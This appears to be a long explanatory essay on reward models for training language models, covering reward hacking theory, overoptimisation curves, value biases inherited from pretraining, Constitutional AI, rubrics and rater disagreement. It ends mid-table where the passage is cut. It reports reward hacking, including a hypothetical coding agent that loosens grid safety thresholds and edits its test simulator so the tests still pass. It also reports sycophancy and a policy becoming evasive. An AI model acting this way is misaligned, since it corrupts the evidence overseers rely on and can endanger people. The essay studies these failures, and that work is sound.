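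The requirement is weaker when the list of policies is finite. The points on the map then have gaps between them, so one plane can tilt slightly relative to the other without changing the order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. But the room for error can be very small. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. If the true reward ranks all four differently, a simplified proxy can ignore the difference between only one pair before it becomes trivial.

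Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to a person's broader values, so it would have to encode those values too or risk being hacked. This inference is about as close as the theory of reward hacking comes to proving that an evaluator must contain all of the values it is meant to serve.

The conclusion depends on a definition of hackability that its creators concede may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either one. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters if its proxy would give that outcome a low score. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

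*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the spending example, with (4, 4) as the base, (10, 0) is reward hacking but (8, 2) is not, though (8, 2) is past the best point and so counts as overoptimisation. An imperfect reward model can meet this standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that the reward functions its method produces are not hackable.

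### Rare mistakes

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with labels it wasn't trained on. This average can hide the mistakes that matter most. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of how this happens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 answers from the starting model are good, with a true reward of 0, and one is bad, with a true reward of −1. An AI judge gives the good answers 0 but gives the bad ones +1. The judge misranks only about one in 500 pairs of answers drawn from the starting model, and its mean squared error is 0.004. Optimising the policy against this judge multiplies the probability of each bad answer by e^(1/τ) before rescaling, where τ is the weight on the KL penalty.

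| Weight on the KL penalty (τ) | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but its mistake is harmless when the penalty is strong, and almost every answer is bad when the penalty is weak.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general bound on the damage:

regret ≤ (1/2τ) × coverage factor × error on the labelled answers

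Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the one developers would get by optimising the true reward with the same penalty. The error is the variance of the difference between the judge's scores and the true ones. The coverage factor is roughly the largest ratio between how often a trained policy gives some answer and how often that answer appears in the labelled sample. In the last row of the table, the coverage factor is about 957 if the labelled sample comes from the starting model, because the share of bad answers has risen from 0.1% to nearly 96%. The bound is loose (it allows a regret of 19 when the actual regret is 1.6), but it shows how a tiny average error can lead to a large loss. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a similar bound, in which the distance between the policy's answers and the reward model's training data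 amplifies the reward model's error on that data.

More labels help only if they cover the answers that training could make common. Suppose that there are 1,000 bad answers, that τ is 0.1, and that each label corrects the judge only on the exact answer labelled. The theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues then implies that even 1.8 million labels on typical answers from the starting model would probably leave the trained policy giving a bad answer at least a fifth of the time. About 20,000 labels would probably be enough if developers drew the answers by envelope sampling, which favours any answer that could become common after training on some reward close to the judge's.

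A real reward model generalises from a labelled answer to similar ones, so the gap should be smaller in practice. But the researchers found the same pattern in two experiments, one on writing clinical notes and one on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with typical answers, but decreased when they used envelope samples instead. The method assumes the judge starts fairly close to the true reward, which developers usually can't verify.

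### What happened in training

A reward model may need to contain little knowledge. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used 900 human choices between clips to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. They did not know how to write a reward function for a backflip, but a person could recognise a better attempt. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model probably learned little about robots or movement in general. It only had to rank the clips the robot was producing at each stage, and people supplied new comparisons as the robot improved.

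To choose which clips to show people, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude way to find where the reward model is unsure, and in some tasks it made the results worse. Collecting new comparisons throughout training mattered more. Without them, the Pong agent sometimes played endless rallies.

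A reward model can also depend on the particular policy it was trained alongside. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used finished reward models to train new policies from random starting points, and found that training could fail. A likely reason is that a new policy tries kinds of behaviour that the raters never saw from the old one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised policies against each proxy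 and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy's top-scoring one becomes the output. This doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it does change which answers come out, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

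- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's faults undo the gain. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain is back to zero by d = 5. If β were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and would come at four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000.

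β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so larger reward models helped mainly by reducing the later decline. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty didn't raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this.

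Gao and colleagues also explain why random errors alone can't account for the decline. Picking answers with high scores means picking some that were just lucky. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, then half of any gain in the proxy is real and half is luck. The true reward rises less than the scores suggest, but it never falls. For it to fall, the proxy must make systematic errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may give high scores to answers far longer than any in that data. The researchers attribute β mostly to errors of this kind. Because their experiment used the gold model's scores as the true reward, it can't show what happens when the labels are wrong about what people want.

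They found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A small K limits the gain, but once K is large, the comparison data limits it instead, and further optimisation risks making the answers worse. The best K therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. To double the best K, developers have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000.

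Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score that a policy reached rose almost linearly with √(log M), which grows only from about 2.5 to 3.6. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, while formulas with faster growth fitted much worse. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. The close fit is a little surprising because reward models generalise, whereas in the theoretical model the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. They also note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

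### Why a perfect ranking can teach badly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even perfect accuracy isn't enough. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. They also measure reward variance, which is how widely the scores differ among the answers the policy is likely to give.

Suppose a reward model gives gibberish a score of 0 and gives every answer the policy is likely to produce a score between 0.90 and 0.91, in perfect order of quality. Its accuracy is 100%, but the likely answers' scores are so close together that the training algorithm gets only a weak signal about which ones to favour. Razin and colleagues prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of its answers' scores raised to the power −1/3. If the same answers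 had scores spread from 0 to 1, the variance would be 10,000 times larger and this minimum time about 22 times shorter.

They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at training a policy than one that misranks almost every pair of answers. With 100 possible answers there are 4,950 pairs, and the theorem allows the inaccurate model to rank as few as 99 of them correctly. Those 99 can be the pairs that place one good answer above all the others, and a large reward gap between that answer and the rest could quickly move the policy to it. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, but experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

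In some of those experiments, training on a proxy with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had already found that, on a few of their tasks, policies trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on the true reward. They suggest that the human feedback gave more useful guidance along the way.

The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may work poorly for another. Standard tests of reward models don't account for this, because they use a fixed set of answers, often from other language models. Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which reward models that scored higher on such tests did not produce better language models.

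Their theorems concern how fast training goes, not where it ends up. High variance in the scores moves the policy quickly towards higher-scoring answers, so if the scores are wrong, it also speeds up overoptimisation. A good reward model must correctly rank the answers that the policy being trained gives, and separate their scores clearly.

### Optimisation pressure and fresh labels

How accurate a reward model must be depends on the training. It has to be reliable on the answers the policy might give before the next batch of labels arrives, and stronger optimisation widens the range of those answers.

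Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work out the extreme case. Their agent knows exactly how the world works and does whatever maximises a fixed proxy, which scores only outcomes. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain if the average result is to be acceptable:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(s‖u)

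The lowest acceptable value is s, on a scale that runs up to 1, and u is roughly the value that would result if the agent maximised a reward unrelated to anything people want. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and u. The number p is the agent's average chance of being able to bring about a given outcome if it tried, calculated for the outcome with the highest such chance. With invented values of 0.5 for s, 0.01 for u and one in a million for p, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least D/p, or about 2.3 million, bits. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so that would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. The factor 1/p appears because most safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can attain at least one.

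Marklund and colleagues think the amount of information required would be impossibly large for a very capable agent. Their theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But human values have more structure than that. A dislike of being deceived, for instance, applies to countless outcomes. The researchers extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, and argue that this would hardly reduce the requirement. But their argument depends on all the outcomes in a group being out of reach whenever one is, which seems too pessimistic. Some of the information could also come from the text the reward model was first trained on, rather than from labels.

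They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than it would with no information. A crude reward model can therefore be useful if developers stop optimising soon enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of the underlying geometry, the proxy and the true reward diverge when optimisation reaches an edge of the set of possible behaviours. In the spending example, the edge is the budget limit, which the algorithm reaches at (6, 4).

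Instead of stopping the algorithm, a person can correct it with fresh labels. At (6, 4), one more unit of x₂ would add more true value than one more unit of x₁. If the person changes the proxy to √x₂ at that point, the algorithm moves back towards (5, 5), and the person can switch it off there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates guarantee steady improvement, as long as the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, the algorithm wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with the rate of updates. If the algorithm can also leave the omitted attributes untouched, a proxy with only two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best possible state. The proxy can then be very simple at any moment, but the person updating it still has to know which attributes matter most.

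Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of fresh labels from their curve for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. With the invented coefficients used earlier and d = 3, four rounds raise the predicted gain from about 2.3 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues assume, but did not test, that the coefficients stay the same in every round. Retraining does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from random noise.

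Wang, Tian and colleagues are less optimistic about repeated updates in their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They propose that reward hacking comes from compressing many human concerns into one score and then optimising that score hard. Compression gives different answers the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may look equally good. This does harm when the answers differ in value and the worse one is easier to produce. It is not harmful by itself, since the cleaning robot's proxy also treated some policies as equal safely. They add that a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

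The survey sorts the known exploits into four levels. A policy may inflate surface features such as length or politeness, invent reasoning for an answer it guessed, exploit the particular judge's biases, or alter the tests and logs the judge relies on. Altering the tests and logs also corrupts the evidence for later labels. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. A rater who saw only the outage count and test results would approve, and retraining on that approval would teach the reward model to score the same behaviour even higher.

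## Where does a reward model get its picture of human values?

When raters make mistakes, a choice between two answers conveys less than its maximum of one bit. How often raters agree gives a rough idea of how much less. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each rater independently gets it wrong with the same probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

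(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

which makes e about 16%. A label with that error rate carries at most

1 + e · log₂ e + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e) ≈ 0.36 bits

about which answer is right. A million such labels carry at most about 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes, which is the size of a plain text file of about 7,500 words.

InstructGPT's reward model has 6 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 12 gigabytes in all. It was trained on raters' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Even if the raters had ranked nine answers to every prompt without a mistake, the rankings would have carried only about 76 kilobytes of information, and the model is more than 150,000 times that size.

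Changing the assumptions doesn't bring the total anywhere near 12 gigabytes. Raters probably make fewer mistakes on easy pairs. In the extreme case, they would agree perfectly on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, and the average label would carry 0.46 bits. If raters disagree because their values differ, a label could carry up to a full bit about the person who gave it, or 125 kilobytes for a million labels. If they share a mistake, such as overrating confident answers, they agree more often than they are right, and the labels carry less than 45 kilobytes about the value target.

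But most of a reward model's parameters presumably deal with grammar, facts and everything else that reading requires, and many are redundant, so the size of the weights doesn't measure how much the model contains about values. A description of human values might fit into 45 kilobytes for a reader who already understood the language and the world, but the labels can't have supplied that understanding. The labels on the 2,000 or so comparisons that lifted Gao and colleagues' reward models above chance contain at most 250 bytes. That is too little to teach a system to read, so most of what a reward model uses must have been there before the first label.

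### What the starting model supplies

Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), a paper on choosing between language models, says that pretrained models "bake in the requisite semantic understanding".

Early reward models judged narrow qualities, such as the usefulness of a summary, but developers increasingly train general-purpose ones, according to the same paper. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends the first stage by training the reward model itself on large amounts of unlabelled data before it receives any labels.

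Meta started the reward models for its 2023 Llama 2 chat models from versions of the chat models themselves. Its engineers wanted each reward model to have the chat model's knowledge, because without some of it, the reward model might favour made-up answers. They collected about 1.4 million comparisons of their own, which would carry about 64 kilobytes of information at 0.36 bits each. Larger reward models were generally more accurate when trained on the same labels. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies much of a reward model's picture of human values, although larger models may also learn more from each label.

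The InstructGPT team's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as the reward model used to train it. A reward model of 175 billion parameters could predict the raters' choices better, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computation. The small reward model still improved the large policy, so an evaluator can be useful without containing everything the policy contains. But a small evaluator may miss errors that a larger one would catch.

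Results were similar whether the reward model started from plain GPT-3 or from a version already trained to imitate human-written answers. General pretraining therefore seems to have mattered more than the imitation training. Training on the labels more than once made the reward model worse at predicting new ones, because it began to fit the particular comparisons it had seen.

### Love and freedom

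If pretraining supplies much of a reward model's content, reward models built on different language models should favour different things even when they are trained on the same labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading public reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In earlier work, the group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

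To measure the difference, the researchers used 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. Words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect a real preference.

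The Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ in emphasis. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. On a second word list, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity, but the results for negative questions were less consistent.

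Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the words, both before and after instruction training. They also ran the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty backwards, so that it takes any two language models and gives the score that would turn the first into the second:

score = τ · log( P₂(answer) / P₁(answer) ) + a constant

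The raw ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two models' probabilities. Of the 85,517 tokens scored for the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

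The researchers then trained their own reward models from a Gemma model and a Llama model, using the same settings and data. On a set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. By the earlier estimate, that many labels carry about 4.5 kilobytes of information, and presumably few of them had much to do with love or freedom.

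More labels do not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, still differed from both other families after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve its biases.

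One-word answers are an unusual test, though the group's earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers. More importantly, the study compares reward models with each other and not with people, so it doesn't establish whether Gemma's emphasis or Llama's is closer to what the raters wanted. It does show that identical labels can produce reward models with different values.

Schneier on Security's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Reward Modeling of Generative AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study called SEAL, which offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Where AI labellers disagreed with the human preferences in a dataset, reward models failed to match those preferences 26% of the time. SEAL attributes many of these failures to ambiguous examples, so inherited bias may explain only some of them.

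### A reward signal before any comparisons

A language model may contain a usable reward signal before anyone turns it into a reward model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. They assume that the people who wrote the training text chose each token to score well on some unknown reward, with a little randomness. They then prove that a standard method for finding the reward that best explains those choices solves the same mathematical problem as learning to predict the next token. A trained language model therefore already contains a solution, and the reward for a whole answer is

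reward = α · log P(answer | prompt) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where α describes how random the writers' choices were. If a model gives one answer a probability of e^(−20) and another e^(−22), and α is 1, the first answer scores 2 points higher. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that a rater would prefer it 88% of the time. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) similarly recovers a reward from models that developers have trained on expert demonstrations.

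This approach relies mostly on its assumption about the writers. Under that assumption, an answer is good to the extent that people would have been likely to write it, but people also write insults and repeat popular myths. A developer can reduce this problem by showing the model an answer, asking whether it is correct, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. Li and colleagues point out that this common technique is a special case of their formula.

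The theoretical guarantee also weakens as answers get longer. The error in a predicted preference is at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. Even with α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound for a 100-token answer allows an error of 0.5, which could make a strong preference look like no preference.

The method did better in practice than this bound suggests. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, it was right 70.2% of the time without any extra training. The best of four conventionally trained reward models scored 70.1%. On the hardest pairs, though, the method scored 49.4%, which is about chance, while the best trained reward model scored 56.1%. The underlying model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the result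 doesn't show how much pretraining alone contributed.

A short written instruction could change which standard the model applied. When told to judge as an academic would, it matched academic preferences 77% of the time and entertainment preferences 53% of the time. When told to judge from the point of view of entertainment, it matched entertainment preferences 72% of the time and academic preferences 30% of the time.

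### Standards that fit on a page

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, depends on this ability. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels about harm. They wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers told it to criticise its own answer according to one of the principles and then rewrite it, and they trained a language model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave both answers and a principle to a language model as a multiple-choice question, and used the probabilities it gave to the options as the label.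 They trained a reward model on these labels and on human labels about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels about harm.

Bai and colleagues remark that the principles are worth studying carefully because they contain so few bits of information. Everything else about harm had to come from the model that applied them. In a test on 438 pairs of answers, larger language models were better at choosing the more helpful, honest and harmless answer, and step-by-step reasoning improved their choices further. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

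In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced the constitution to a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They expressed it in nine sentences, one of which asked which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The sentences total about 1,000 characters, though the prompts also included a few worked examples. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters used these prompts to label 97,706 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained reward models on the labels.

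The largest of these reward models did nearly as well on some tests as one trained with principles about specific problems, such as a stated desire for power or survival. It also detected ordinary harmful answers better than a reward model of the same size trained on human labels about helpfulness and harm. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on having its own identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that such statements are less clearly connected to the good of humanity.

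They also trained smaller reward models, with 6.4 to 52 billion parameters, on the same labels. These learned to recognise ordinary harm fairly well but struggled with most of the subtler traits, for which the general principle seemed to work only at 175 billion parameters. A kilobyte of text can select a standard only if the model applying it already contains most of that standard, just as a ten-character shelf mark can locate a book only if the book is already in the library. The experiment would hardly have worked without this existing knowledge, but researchers disagree about what such knowledge proves about how hard it is to give AI systems human values.

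The general principle also had drawbacks. A policy trained only on the AI labels became evasive after about 250 training steps and kept referring people to human experts. Adding an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness prevented this. Kundu and colleagues also found that detailed principles gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

### Rubrics

Since 2025, many developers have made the written standard longer and more specific. A rubric is a list of criteria for answering one prompt, and an AI judge checks an answer against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If a rubric has an essential criterion with weight 1.0,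 an important one with weight 0.7 and an optional one with weight 0.3, an answer that misses only the important one gets 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In another version, which worked better, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

For one comparison, the researchers trained policies on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on another 1,000.

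| What the judge used to give rewards | Test score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers raised the HealthBench score by about 8 points, even though the model received no new human information about the prompts. Most of that gain presumably came from making explicit what language models already contained. Reference answers added about 4 points more. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained with them. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than rubrics for individual prompts because it missed what each prompt required.

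Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether judges could tell good medical answers from versions deliberately made worse. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate and helped small judges most, so the added text can make up for some of what a small judge lacks.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes how cheap such training has become: the AI judge in its experiment cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The experiment used 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-selected yes-or-no criteria each. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. On 81 prompts kept for testing, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. A check with a different judge also showed a gain but was inconclusive, so some of the improvement may reflect the first judge's preferences.

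Some developers generate the criteria with a model, and others extract them from pairwise comparisons, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a system that revises its rubrics as the policy changes, but warns that all these methods depend on the quality of the criteria. DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model discussed in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), writes the principles it judges by, as well as its critiques, when it evaluates an answer.

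### When the inherited standard is skewed

If most of the standard comes from pretraining, so do many of its faults. Kundu and colleagues call it a potentially huge problem that their method leaves the AI to interpret what is good for humanity. They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and to reflect the pretraining data in some complicated way. Reading the nine sentences would not reveal which interpretation the judge applied. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that developers may find it hard to notice a bias in the interpretation before they release the system.

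Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a policy trained on AI feedback is optimising an approximation of another model's approximation of human values. The reward therefore reflects the AI judge's blind spots and stylistic preferences, which the policy can then learn.

Optimisation can turn a slight bias into an extreme one. Suppose a language model gives a 60% probability to an answer that emphasises freedom and 40% to one that emphasises love, and developers use the model's own log-probabilities as the reward. The score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL weight τ of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the freedom answer by e^(4.05), or about 58, which raises its probability from 60% to about 99%. The KL penalty limits the change but can't correct the original bias, because it pulls the policy back towards the model that supplied the bias. Li and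 colleagues warn of this self-reinforcement and suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules. They also show that repeating the process with the new policy's own reward would change nothing, since the policy is already optimal for that reward.

Human labels can correct an inherited bias, but rater errors make this slow. Suppose a new reward model picks the right answer in 95% of pairs, and raters are wrong 16% of the time, independently of the reward model. A rater will contradict it in about 19% of pairs. The reward model is wrong in only about a fifth of those cases, and the rater is wrong in the rest. If two raters independently contradict it on the same pair, the chance that it is wrong rises to about 59%. Developers could therefore learn more by collecting several labels on pairs where they suspect a bias than by collecting single labels on typical pairs.

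This works only if the raters don't share the bias. Raters who grew up with the same assumptions as the people who wrote the pretraining text may approve of the same skewed answers. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers who choose a base model are choosing values as well as performance. A developer could compare reward models built on several base models and ask people about the cases where the models disagree, though this would not reveal a bias that all the base models share.

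## What can be learned about values from the labels of human raters?

Raters can correct the biases that a reward model inherits from pretraining only if their labels reflect their own standards. A label records that one person picked one answer over another on one occasion. To infer what the person values from such labels, developers need assumptions about how people choose, and the labels alone can't confirm all of those assumptions.

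### How often raters agree

Two people who choose between two answers at random agree half the time. Paid raters agree more often than that, but not by a wide margin. InstructGPT's agreement rates are similar to those in three other projects: *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which compared chat models, and *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions.

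| Project | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Two raters on 119 examples | 72% |
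| *HREF* | Each of four raters with the others | 67.0% |

The researchers on the summary project agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with their raters. In HREF, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. Raters agree more on coarser questions. For example, the two raters in *How Far Can Camels Go?* agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

Combining raters helps a little. On part of the summary data, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. Random mistakes would produce almost the same figures. If every pair of summaries has a right answer and everyone, including the researchers, randomly misses it 17% of the time, the expected rates are 72% and 78%.

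Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, and that for every pair of answers, 83% of people prefer one and 17% prefer the other. The arithmetic is the same, so the expected figures are again 72% and 78%. This means we can't tell from agreement rates whether a dissenting rater has made an error or wants something different. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work that traces disagreement to ambiguous text and differing values as well as to error.

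Raters are also inconsistent in their own scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help. Another scored the harm of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 in one wording and 0 in another. On pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

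The researchers classified 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They concluded that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference and gave a score because the task required one. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

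Averaging across raters doesn't remove the effect of this inconsistency. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the most inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

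Consistency checks also miss raters who apply a different standard from the intended one. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still be consistent. Instructions affect the labels too. The InstructGPT team told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and suspects this is why the model sometimes hedged too much. For example, when a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved.

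### One score for people who disagree

Suppose someone asks for comments on a short story, and three raters compare four replies. A reply gets a point each time a rater prefers it to another.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 1st | 1st | 4th | 6 |
| Gentle criticism | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
| Praise only | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 3 |
| A rewrite without comments | 4th | 3rd | 3rd | 2 |

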